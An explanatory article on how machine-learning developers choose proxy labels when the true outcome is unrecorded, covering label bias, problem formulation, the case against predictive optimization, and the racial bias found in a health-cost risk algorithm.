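# Proxy labels and scarce training data in machine learning

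## Why the label a model needs is often missing

In supervised learning, software learns to predict an answer, called a label, from past examples that already have one. A spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as spam or ordinary mail, and software that reads chest X-rays learns from images that radiologists have marked as healthy or diseased. Collecting the emails or X-rays is usually cheap, but getting the labels costs far more, and often nobody has recorded the answer the designers want. The designers then use a proxy label, which is something closely related that has been recorded, such as medical bills in place of illness or arrests in place of offences.

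### Features, labels and held-out data

Suppose a hospital group runs a care program for patients with complex needs. The program has a few hundred places for many thousands of patients, so the group wants a model that predicts who needs the extra care most. For each past patient, the developers collect features, which are facts available at the time of the decision, such as age, diagnoses, prescriptions and the previous year's hospital visits. They also record a label, which in the simplest case is a yes or no for whether the patient turned out to need extra care. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions from the features are as close as possible to the labels.

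A model can score well on its training patients simply by memorizing them, so developers hold some patients back and test the model on those. In *Enhancing cause of death prediction*, Al-Garadi, Desai and colleagues (2026) used the records of 48,547 dead patients from two American hospital systems, with 70% for training, 10% for choosing the model's settings and 20% for the final test. A held-out test measures performance on new cases from the same source, but it is weak evidence of performance elsewhere. When the team ran each hospital's model on the other hospital's patients, performance fell considerably.

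No column in the hospital's database directly records who needed care, although the example has so far assumed that somebody wrote this down. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) calls an unrecorded idea like need a latent construct. Need is also the target construct, the thing the designers want the model to predict, whether or not anyone has recorded it. The target variable is the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict, such as each patient's medical costs in the following year. Because costs stand in for need, each patient's cost figure is a proxy label. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) describes a commercial tool that works this way, which health systems rely on to select patients for such programs.

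Google's teaching material for developers describes a company that wants to mail coupons to bicycle owners. Its data doesn't show who owns a bicycle, only who recently bought one. Most of these buyers are owners, but some bought the bicycle as a gift. The proxy is good enough for coupons, but whether it would be good enough for a use with more at stake depends on who the exceptions are.

### Why the right label is missing

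Some events go unrecorded because the people who would record them never learn of them. A court that wants to predict whether a defendant will offend again would need to know which past defendants did, but the police learn of only some offences. In the United States in 2024, victims or others reported about 48% of violent victimizations and 30% of property victimizations to the police (Tapp and Coen, 2025, *Criminal Victimization, 2024*). Those figures come from a government survey of a sample of households about crimes they have suffered, so they also cover crimes that police data leave out (Remrey and Tinney, 2026, *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024*). But a model needs a label for each person, and the survey yields only totals, which cannot link an unreported burglary to a particular defendant.

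Reporting also varies by offence. In the 2024 survey, the reporting rate was 73% for robbery and 24% for rape or sexual assault. The exact gap deserves some caution because both rates had changed a lot from the year before, from 42% for robbery and 46% for rape or sexual assault, and the 2024 estimates rest on half the usual sample.

Other labels exist but arrive too late, even for an outcome as clear as death. Al-Garadi and colleagues report that state death data in the United States can lag by a year to a year and a half, and national data by up to two years, because officials have to collect, process and check them. For some targets, the delay is part of the definition. A label for ten-year cardiovascular risk, for example, takes ten years to arrive.

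Expert time is the next obstacle. A specialist can determine whether a patient has dementia by examining the patient or reading the whole chart, but specialists don't have time to do this for everyone in a large study. Researchers with hundreds of thousands of patients instead write rules that search the records for diagnosis codes. *Investigating Primary Care Indications to Improve the Quality of Electronic Health Record* (Sunog, Magdamo and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that such rules caught between 8% and 79% of the cases that experts identified. Collecting better labels can also take time from the people being measured. A data scientist on a mathematics tutoring platform told Guerdan and colleagues that even if the team could test students more often, it would be wrong to do so, because every extra test takes time out of an already crowded school year.

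Finally, the label may sit in a database that the developers are not allowed to use. UCLA Health described an example in December 2023. California law at the time released full death data only for law enforcement or fraud prevention, so hospitals could not use it to update their own records. Researchers followed 11,698 seriously ill patients and compared the hospital's records with a more limited public death file. The hospital had correctly marked 2,920 patients as dead but still listed another 676 dead patients as alive, which is 19% of all the deaths. Staff kept sending them letters about flu shots and cancer screening. A fuller account of the work, *Patient characteristics and health system encounters of decedents not marked deceased*, adds that a clinician or staff member had known of some of these deaths, but nobody had updated the field that marks a patient as dead. Privacy rules can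 also limit how much data researchers receive. For *Estimating the burden of underdiagnosis within England*, researchers received 2 million patient records from a database of more than 14 million, and later judged that this was too few.

### What nobody can observe and what nobody has paid for

Describing all these obstacles as "no data available" obscures the choice of whether to pay for labels. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and economist who studies medical algorithms, asks in his lecture slides on heart attacks, *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, "How would we get the data if money were no object?" He then gives the example of drug trials, which pay to collect their labels. In a trial of a dementia drug, staff screen every participant on a fixed schedule, whereas a hospital database contains a diagnosis only if the patient happened to come in and a doctor checked for the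 disease.

Dementia, skill at mathematics and death are all measurable by that test, although somebody has to pay, wait or grant permission. Offences that no one witnessed or reported are not, because no amount of money would reveal them for each defendant. If the true outcome is merely expensive to measure, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues advise collecting it for a small subset of people. This provides evidence about the proxy's errors. If the outcome can't be obtained, they suggest simulating it under a range of assumptions and checking whether the conclusions hold across the range. Simulation shows only how much the conclusions depend on guesses about the proxy's errors.

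The line between the two can shift, though. Speeding can be estimated without police records. The same paper cites research that used the movement of mobile phones to estimate how much people actually speed in different neighborhoods, and found that ticketing still varied after adjusting for it. Medical need is a harder case. A panel of doctors could examine every patient, at great cost, but would still have to agree on what counts as need. Agreeing on that is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture, and more money alone would not solve it.

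### Where substitutes come from

Developers who lack the label they want have a few other sources. Organizations keep records for billing, policing or treatment. Website users tag their own posts, with hashtags such as "#depressed", and react to what they see by clicking, rating or buying. These tags and reactions are organic labels, which people produce for their own purposes and developers reuse. Developers can also pay annotators to look at examples and label them.

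The remaining source of labels is another model. Al-Garadi and colleagues used LLaMA 3, a large language model, to sort deaths described in obituaries, memorial websites and crowdfunding pages into 16 cause categories. They used these categories as features and took their labels from official death records. A team without access to those records might use the model's categories as labels instead. This is quick, but it passes the first model's mistakes on to the second, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) identifies semi-automated labels as especially likely to compound existing biases in a dataset.

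Unlike all of these, a trusted label comes from the best method available, such as a specialist's examination or an official death register. Trusted labels are normally too scarce to train on, so they are mainly used to check the cheaper ones.

### Measures of success

Work on labels often uses two measures, precision and recall. Suppose that 200 patients need extra care and a model flags 250, of whom 150 need it. Precision is the share of flagged patients who need care, 150 out of 250, or 60%. Recall is the share of patients in need whom the model flags, 150 out of 200, or 75%; medical papers call it sensitivity. The two can differ widely in practice. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.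 The model raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, a recall of 33%.

AUC, short for area under the curve, measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient in need a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who is not in need. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

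Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond chance. If two annotators each mark a random 20% of patients as in need, they will agree on 68% of patients by chance (4% where both say yes and 64% where both say no). Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Annotators who agree on 84% of these patients would have a kappa of (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

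Every one of these measures requires something to count as the right answer. In a held-out test that is normally the proxy label.

### Random label error and label bias

The effect of a faulty label depends more on where its errors fall than on how many there are. Random label errors are unrelated to the features or to group membership. Label bias is systematic, meaning that the gap between the label and the target construct depends on the features or the group.

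| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly in need | 200 | 200 |
| Marked in need, with a random 20% of labels flipped | 320 | 320 |
| Marked in need, with 10% of need missed in A and 40% in B | 180 | 120 |

Flipping a random fifth of the labels turns 40 of the 200 patients in need into "no" and 160 of the other 800 into "yes", which leaves 320 marked as in need. The apparent rate is 32% in both groups, far above the true 20%, and half the patients marked as in need are not, but the groups still look equal. If a patient's true probability of need is *p*, the probability that the label reads "yes" is 0.2 + 0.6*p*, which rises with *p*. With enough examples, a model can therefore still rank patients correctly, and anyone who knows the flip rate can recover the true rate by calculating (0.32 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.2. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) states more generally that,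 given enough data, random noise leaves a model's parameters where correct measurements would have put them. This slightly overstates the case for yes-or-no labels, because the noise raises the apparent rate from 20% to 32%. Noise also increases the number of examples needed.

The biased label gives apparent rates of 18% in group A and 12% in group B. More data only makes the estimates of those rates more precise. A model that predicts this label perfectly flags 180 people in group A and 120 in group B, so it misses 20 patients in need in group A and 80 in group B.

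Yet the biased label scores much better on the usual measures. It is wrong for about 100 of the 2,000 patients, compared with about 400 for the randomly flipped label, and its kappa with true need is 0.83, compared with 0.49. Someone choosing between the two by overall agreement would pick the label that is biased against group B.

The held-out test will not reveal the gap either. The held-out patients' labels have the same omissions, so the model that repeats them scores 100%. A model that correctly found all 400 people in need would score lower, with 95% accuracy and 75% precision, because the test would count 100 of its correct answers as false alarms. This is probably much of why Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, describe bias from badly measured proxies as harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias.

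Something similar happens with real predictions of death. Sicker patients are more likely to drop out of a hospital's records, and their deaths then go unrecorded. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* points out that a model whose predicted risks are correct will then appear to predict too many deaths. Adjusting the model to match the recorded deaths would make its predictions too low. Fairness audits have the same weakness when they use the training label. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) examined criminal risk assessments, where arrest commonly replaces offence in both training and evaluation. It found on two real datasets that even small biases in the arrest label could call an audit's conclusions into question.

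Adding features can improve a model's test score while making its predictions of the outcome of interest worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give the example of two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. It takes fewer offenses to acquire the same record there, so that person has probably offended less. If the neighborhood itself has little effect on behavior, that person is also less likely to offend in the future, but more likely to be arrested. Adding neighborhood as a feature therefore improves the model's predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of offending.

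The paper proves a general version. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y′* the proxy, *Z* the extra feature and *X* the other features. Suppose the model's prediction is linear in *Z*. If *Z*'s correlations with *Y* and *Y′* have opposite signs among people with the same *X*, then leaving *Z* out reduces the average squared error on the true outcome. When the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, more information helps as usual. Developers can compute the correlation with *Y′* from their data, but for the correlation with *Y* they need either the label they lack or an argument about how the proxy came about.

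Comparing a label with a source that does not share its errors exposes label bias. Sunog and colleagues matched patients with diabetes in a Massachusetts hospital network to the state's death register by name, birth date, sex and zip code, and found 3,638 who had died between 2014 and 2021. The network's own records were missing 25.6% of the deaths among patients with a primary care doctor in the network and 42.9% among those without one. The register also showed that patients without such a doctor, whose deaths were missing more often, died at roughly twice the rate of the state's general population at every age, while the rate for patients with one was close to the general population's.

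## Turning a goal into a target variable, and when to stop

A manager who asks for a model usually describes a goal, such as better sales leads or fewer school dropouts, and somebody then has to turn it into a target variable. Passi and Barocas (2019) describe how this happens in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. One of them spent six months as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company and observed a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp. CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car and sold these leads to car dealers. It wanted to improve the quality of its leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

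The business team first had to agree on what lead quality meant. Some thought it depended on the person's salary and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock, but they settled on whether the dealer could finance the purchase. Dealers had different rules for approving loans, so the model would have to match each lead with a dealer likely to approve one. CarCorp had processed almost two million leads in 2017, but few dealers told it which ones they had approved, so the team turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily in approvals. It had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, because American law barred it from getting exact scores without the person's consent. Market research suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the target variable became whether a lead's score was above 500.

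The model never worked. Many leads had a credit score range of 476–525, which straddles the cut-off of 500, and the data scientist's attempts to separate them did at best slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax data by zip code didn't help, the team decided not to pay for a commercial dataset, and the project stopped two months later. Passi and Barocas describe the result as a chain of proxies, in which the credit score stood for the dealer's decision, which stood for whether the lead could get finance, which stood for the lead's quality. Even a perfect model would have missed part of the original goal, because a lead's score is the same for every dealer and so could not have helped CarCorp choose between them. When a business analyst later explained the failure, he talked about how hard it is to tell one kind of bad credit from another, which he had come to see as the problem the team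 was solving.

### Where data scientists bend and where they don't

Guerdan and colleagues found similar improvisation beyond CarCorp when they interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, for *Measurement as Bricolage*. Each described a past project and then worked through a hypothetical one. The sample is small and came from the researchers' professional contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of what data scientists do than of how often they do it.

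The interviewees weighed five things when they chose a target variable. The first two were construct validity and predictive performance, which is how accurately a model can predict the variable. They also considered simplicity, meaning how easily they could explain and maintain the model, and portability, meaning whether other schools or clinics would have the same data. The last was how much money, staff and other people's time the variable would require.

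Several of them had a fixed minimum for predictive performance, and one used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether a project should go ahead, but nobody described a comparable minimum for validity. They accepted a looser fit with the construct if it made the model simpler or cheaper, particularly when they thought little was at stake. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that this is because performance is a single number, whereas judging validity takes several kinds of evidence. But if a team gives up some validity to get over an AUC of 0.7, its model predicts the target more accurately while the target is further from what the team wanted to predict.

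### Five ways to rework a target variable

The easiest approach is to reuse a formulation from an earlier project, which the study calls piggybacking. One interviewee who worked on university admissions suggested predicting whether a student's college grade average would be above 3.0, because other teams had done so. This saves time and allows comparison with earlier work, but choices that suited one setting may not suit another. The director of a team that scored school essays from one to six adopted the field's usual measure, a form of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements far more than small ones. The best model by that measure almost never gave a six, probably because a five is a safer guess when the right score is uncertain. Some students would rewrite an essay 30 to 60 times to get a perfect score, so the team had to find a measure that gave them a chance of getting one.

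Composing means building one target from several outcomes. A data scientist who wanted to predict the "academic work ethic" of new college students thought that test scores showed what a student knew and that grades also reflected effort. The team fitted a regression that predicted grades from test scores and used the difference between actual and predicted grades as the target. If a student's test scores predict a grade average of 3.4 and the actual average is 2.9, the difference is −0.5, a sign of poor work ethic. Some evidence supported this measure. Students with low predicted work ethic were more willing to copy homework in a class the data scientist taught, and the predictions also tracked who stayed in college and graduated. But the difference also reflects anything else that affects grades and isn't captured by test scores, such as illness, a paid job or a strict school. Those things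 could also affect graduation, so they, rather than effort, might explain why the predictions tracked it.

Composite targets can also be hard to defend inside a company. Another interviewee combined several outcomes into a statistical model of student "engagement". When the model showed no improvement in engagement from a new product feature, the engineers and product managers questioned the model. The interviewee went back to a single outcome that they regarded as hard data, while accepting that the combined measure was more valid.

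A team can also swap one outcome for another. One interviewee who wanted to predict complications of diabetes started with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney disease. Kidney disease was easier because the blood and urine markers among the features were closely related to how the outcome was defined, so the model might have been recovering the definition instead of forecasting the disease. The interviewee accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a new method, but would have worried more about it if the model were used in a clinic.

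Bridging uses a small number of trusted labels to check a substitute that is easier to obtain. The data scientist who opposed extra tests on the mathematics tutoring platform wanted to know whether rewriting its lessons helped weak readers, but had reading test scores from only a small fraction of schools. A colleague's paper suggested that performance on one early lesson reflected reading ability. The team trained a neural network to predict the test scores from students' activity in that lesson, checked its predictions at the schools with scores, and used it to identify weak readers at the other schools. By this measure, the rewritten lessons helped weak readers a great deal. However, the team could check the network only at schools that shared scores, and those schools may differ from the rest.

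Refining keeps the same outcome and improves its definition. Veterinary records have no mature equivalent of the standard codes for human diseases, so one data scientist worked with a vet to write rules for deciding which animals had a given disease. They read the clinical notes to find animals the rules had misclassified, then added or changed a rule, such as one about white blood cell counts. They repeated this 20 to 30 times and stopped when the rules covered the main features of the disease. They accepted an error rate of about 10%.

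Refining and bridging both bring in evidence about the construct, from a vet's judgment in one case and reading tests in the other. Swapping doesn't require any such evidence, so a team can go through a list of outcomes, keep whichever gives the best accuracy, and never ask whether it has moved away from the goal. Guerdan and colleagues saw signs in several projects of what they call standard erosion, where people lower their validity requirements over successive rounds. They suggest that teams set a minimum for each criterion before they start. This leaves room to experiment and gives the team a reason to stop if no available target meets the minimums.

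### A flaw that good accuracy concealed

One of the fifteen did stop. The project was a model to flag patients at a general clinic who might have celiac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. The first version predicted test results accurately, but then the data scientist realized that doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already looked ill. The model had learned to tell celiac patients from other sick people, while the clinic would have used it on everyone who came in.

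For example, suppose that 200 of every 1,000 tested patients have the disease, and that the model catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. It flags 160 patients correctly and 80 wrongly, for a precision of 67%. If only 10 of every 1,000 patients at the clinic have the disease, the same model flags 8 correctly and 99 wrongly, and its precision falls to 7%. Precision could be even lower if the model is worse at spotting the disease in people without obvious symptoms, which nobody had tested. Testing the model on held-out patients from this group would not have revealed the problem, because doctors had selected those patients in the same way.

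The team considered several workarounds, but none seemed feasible. It gave up the project, although the project had strong support and was close to completion. The data scientist later came across case-control methods, which suited the project's data. Biostatisticians use these methods when they have sampled sick and healthy people at different rates, but the data scientist's background in machine learning had not included them. Stopping was reasonable given what the team knew, though a biostatistician might have saved the project.

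### Five sources of bias in a target variable

The celiac test was a good label for the patients who had one, but the way patients came to have labels was flawed. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) separate this kind of problem from errors in the label itself, and list five sources of what they call target variable bias. A court predicting which defendants will reoffend if released before trial could face all five.

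Outcome measurement error is the systematic gap between the construct and its proxy, here between new offences and new arrests. Intervention effects arise because past decisions changed the outcomes. If court supervision prevented a defendant from offending, the record shows only that the defendant was not rearrested. A model may then learn that such defendants are low risk, even though supervision lowered their risk.

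The next source is selective labels. Defendants who stayed in jail had no chance to offend outside, so nobody knows what they would have done. Selection bias makes this worse when judges detained some groups more than others, because the groups detained more often are then scarce in the data and the model does worse on them. Finally, confounding occurs when something outside the database affected both the decision and the outcome. A judge may have released a defendant partly after hearing in court that the defendant had a stable home. The people released would then be safer than those detained with identical files, and a model trained on the people released would underestimate the risk of those detained.

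The last four sources matter only when a decision can affect the outcome or whether anyone observes it. A model that estimates the nutritional content of a meal doesn't have these problems, although its labels can still be wrong. *Ground(less) Truth* points out that many laboratory studies of people working with AI use tasks like this one, while hospitals, courts and lenders mostly face tasks that do have these problems.

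The paper also divides the work into two models. A measurement model connects the recorded data to the construct, and a prediction model predicts the measurement model's output. Held-out data can test only the prediction model. Every project has a measurement model, even if nobody wrote it down, and that model rests on assumptions. The most common assumption is that the proxy equals the construct. Five published methods for combining human and machine judgment rely on it, according to the paper's survey of the field.

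The Oracle Test, a thought experiment from earlier work on child welfare, helps expose such assumptions. Designers imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still worry them. At CarCorp, they would still have worried that they didn't know which dealer would lend. But the test would not have caught the flaw in the celiac project, because a perfect predictor of celiac test results is just what the clinic wanted. Designers also have to ask who has a label and why.

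### When the available data choose the target

Published medical work suggests that teams often know about such flaws and carry on. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025) searched for recent papers on tools that use the text of health records to help doctors make decisions, and found ten that met their criteria. They compared what each model predicted with what it would have to predict to meet its stated clinical goal, and found a mismatch in three of the ten.

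The first tool was meant to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by the hospital's official urgency criteria. Its developers trained it on past decisions, which had not always followed those criteria, because relabeling the referrals by hand would have taken too long. The second was meant to find depression that doctors were missing in cancer patients. But the data recorded patients with unnoticed depression as not depressed, so the labels contained the same omissions the tool was meant to fix. The developers tried other proxies and found none good enough. The third was meant to recommend the best treatment for back pain. It predicted which treatment patients had been referred to, but there was no data on whether they got better.

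All three teams acknowledged the problem in their papers but continued the work, justifying it by other goals that the data could support. The referral and depression tools might still save time, and the back pain study could still show whether adding text from the records improved accuracy. These are legitimate things to study, and reporting a partial failure can help the next team. The teams were less careful in their summaries. In the abstract of the back pain paper, the developers wrote that the extra data made models more accurate at "suggesting optimal treatments", which the study could not establish.

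Ten papers are too few to estimate how often targets are mismatched in medical AI. Three may also be an undercount for these ten, because the reviewers worked from the articles, not the underlying data. They could identify a mismatch that the developers had disclosed, but they couldn't confirm that the other seven targets were sound.

Faster tools could worsen the drift towards convenient targets. Software can now train and test a model for each candidate target in moments, so a team can look at dozens where it once had time for two or three. In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) tested how this affects people's choices. The 48 participants, all students who had taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning, used survey data to build a target for whether COVID-19 had harmed a student's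 mental health or academic performance. Each task had ten yes-or-no outcomes, and participants could use one or join two with "or", which gives 55 possible targets for each task.

Each participant did both tasks, using a different interface for each. The plain interface trained a model for any target the participant built and reported the model's performance, mainly its recall. A second interface also ranked all 55 targets by recall. A third ranked them by relevance, using a language model's estimate of how closely the target's wording matched the goal's. The fourth used both measures and put at the top the targets that no other target beat on both.

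People who saw no relevance score chose targets that were less relevant by more than one standard deviation, but got higher recall. Even with the plain interface, which recommended nothing, users on average began with relevant targets and drifted towards ones that were easier to predict. Guo and colleagues call this performance bias. Participants didn't seem to notice it, as they rated their final choices "moderately relevant" whichever interface they had used.

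Judging relevance by the same score that half the interfaces displayed is somewhat circular, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a score built from the participants' own comparisons of targets. They found the same pattern. The language model also agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. For mental health, its kappa with human judges was 0.44, compared with 0.45 between the judges. But similar wording is a crude guide to validity. "Cost of medical care" sounds a lot like "need for medical care", so a score of this kind might well have been high for the flawed target in the health-cost algorithm. The participants were also students with no stake in the result. Experts may be less swayed by a performance score, though the rigid AUC cut-offs in the interviews suggest that it influences them too.

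### The case for not building

*To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) sorts the reasons teams give up on AI systems into six groups: ethical concerns, limited resources, development difficulties, legal concerns, stakeholder feedback, and organizational dynamics. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue that teams should, by default, not build a large class of systems. These systems use what they call predictive optimization, which means using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. One example is predicting applicants' first-year college grades to decide whom to admit. A model that imitates past admissions officers does not qualify, because it predicts a judgment rather than a future event.

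They argue that developers sell these systems by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and that the public has gone along with the systems because of those promises. A system that doesn't deliver on them therefore lacks legitimacy, whatever else one thinks legitimacy requires. They also argue that seven problems, which come from the modeling process itself, undermine the promises.

| Problem | Example from Wang and colleagues |
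|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student at high risk of dropping out may be planning to move to another city, so extra support would do little |
| The target variable differs from the construct | An employer predicts sales figures and ignores how people treat customers and colleagues |
| The training data differ from the place of use | Some courts used a risk tool where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data, and detained too many people |
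| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A simple model with two features nearly matched COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending that had access to 137 |
| Error rates differ between groups | If two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that means the same risk in both will produce unequal rates of false alarms |
| People can't effectively challenge a decision | An automated system in the Netherlands led to false fraud accusations against 30,000 parents |
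| People adapt to the measure | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidney function |

To show that the problems recur, Wang and colleagues went through 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples of predictive optimization and examined eight closely. They report evidence for all 56 combinations of system and problem, but much of it is partial, which can mean that it comes from a related system or from their own analysis. For one life insurance tool, the evidence is partial for all seven problems. They attribute this largely to companies' secrecy. That is plausible, and secrecy is a reason to demand information, but it doesn't prove a fault. They also chose the eight systems because they were important and had enough documentation to criticize, so they may not represent the rest.

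The third premise, that technical fixes can't remove the problems, is the most open to dispute. Wang and colleagues accept that developers could estimate the effects of decisions with causal methods, or replace a complex model with a simple one that people can understand and challenge. But they count such a system as having moved away from predictive optimization, which makes the premise partly true by definition. A developer who makes all the changes they suggest may end up with a system that still predicts people's futures but is much less vulnerable to the paper's objections.

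Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to justify each system before using it, whereas at present critics have to show the harm afterwards. The presumption is weaker when little is at stake, as when a travel agency chooses whom to send advertisements, and stronger when a government imposes a burden that people can't avoid, such as jail. It also depends on the alternatives, and they suggest clear eligibility rules, lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard, and spending more so that there is less to ration. If none of these would avoid serious harm, they allow that the predictive system may be legitimate.

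The most obvious reply is that people and rules rely on poor proxies too. A judge's impression of a defendant is a proxy for risk, and an income threshold is a proxy for need. Wang and colleagues make this case themselves, drawing on work by Johnson and Zhang about how governments ration aid. Officials start with a vague idea of who deserves help, pick a few characteristics that seem relevant, turn them into categories and rarely test whether the result serves its purpose. Human judgment adds inconsistency, cost and bias. Unlike a judge's intuition, a model at least has a stated target that outsiders can examine.

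Wang and colleagues answer that simple formulas a clerk can work out by hand often match machine learning in accuracy, and that governments could test their rules if they chose to. They add that people argue about values while making decisions, whereas a model applies one fixed answer to everybody. These points support simple rules over complex models, but they are a weaker defense of unaided judges.

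Accuracy figures can't settle the matter, because they normally measure how well both sides predict the proxy. If a judge detains people to prevent violence but the data record any new arrest, the judge will look inaccurate for pursuing a different goal, while a model trained on arrests will look good. The same caution applies to the critics' evidence that a two-feature model matches COMPAS, because that comparison also measures how well each predicts a recorded outcome.

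A fairer test compares what happens to people with the system and without it. Liu and colleagues, who include all four critics of predictive optimization, take this approach. They ask what an organization would do if it had no model, which Johnson and Zhang call the bureaucratic counterfactual. An organization allocating housing vouchers would use a loose mix of priorities, including local ties, health needs and old ideas about the deserving poor. A model with a flawed target could do better or worse than that.

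The few results they cite are mixed. In a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, an advising program that used student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the whole program, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from prediction and how much from advising. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for warning schools about likely dropouts found little or no effect. An earlier pilot study randomly gave some employment caseworkers a tool that recommended programs for jobseekers, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

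## Using administrative records as labels: costs, arrests and diagnoses

Developers can reuse an organization's records as labels at little cost, and the records cover nearly everyone who dealt with it. But a bill exists only if a patient received care, a diagnosis only if a doctor looked for the disease, and an arrest only if the police found a suspect. Each record therefore reflects both a person's illness or behavior and how an institution responded to that person.

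### Medical costs in place of medical need

The care-management programs described earlier give patients a team of dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, the tools that select patients for these programs score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Outsiders can rarely see how a commercial tool works. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), however, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had one tool's inputs, label and scores from a large academic hospital, along with data on the patients' later health.

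The main sample was 43,539 white and 6,079 Black insured patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm took a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, and predicted their total medical costs in the next. It did not use race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the program, and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

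The algorithm treated Black and white patients almost equally when judged by cost, the label it was trained to predict. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059.

The researchers then compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score. Based on earlier long-term studies, the gap in blood sugar control alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

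Black patients received the same scores as healthier white patients because the hospital system spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were just as sick. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work and childcare, lower trust in doctors, and doctors' biases. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more preventive care than those assigned to white doctors. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts costs accurately will reproduce the gap in spending.

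To estimate how many Black patients the algorithm kept out of the program, the researchers simulated giving a white patient's place above the cut-off to a Black patient below it if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally sick. The Black share of automatic selections rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A new model would probably not close all of this gap, because the simulation relied on how sick the patients turned out to be, which nobody knows on the day of selection.

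### Retraining the model on a different label

The researchers also trained three models of their own that differed only in the label. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up that year. They tested each model on patients who were not in its training data. For each model, the table shows what the 3% of patients with the highest scores accounted for.

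| Label used for training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The patients selected with the new label had 41% more chronic conditions in total, a large gain for a program that exists to manage them. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore undersell the new label when they describe the three models' performance as notably similar, although the model trained on it was the worst of the three at predicting total costs.

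Cost was still a defensible choice, because the program is partly meant to save money and the Society of Actuaries also judged algorithms on how well they predicted costs when it evaluated ten widely used ones. But avoidable costs would have suited even the financial goal better than total costs, because the evidence suggests that these programs mainly prevent emergencies and increase spending on primary care and help at home.

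None of the three labels measures how much a patient would gain from the program. Health systems assume that the sickest patients gain most, and the study relies on the same assumption. The assumption could be wrong for people who are too ill for extra appointments to help much. Checking it would require comparing similar patients with and without the program.

Doctors helped decide who enrolled, so they could have corrected the scores, but they changed little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%.

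The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same features and training process, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The result is encouraging but somewhat overstates the improvement, because a label built partly from health will do well on a test of health. The experiment also used past data, and the manufacturer had not yet put a new version into use.

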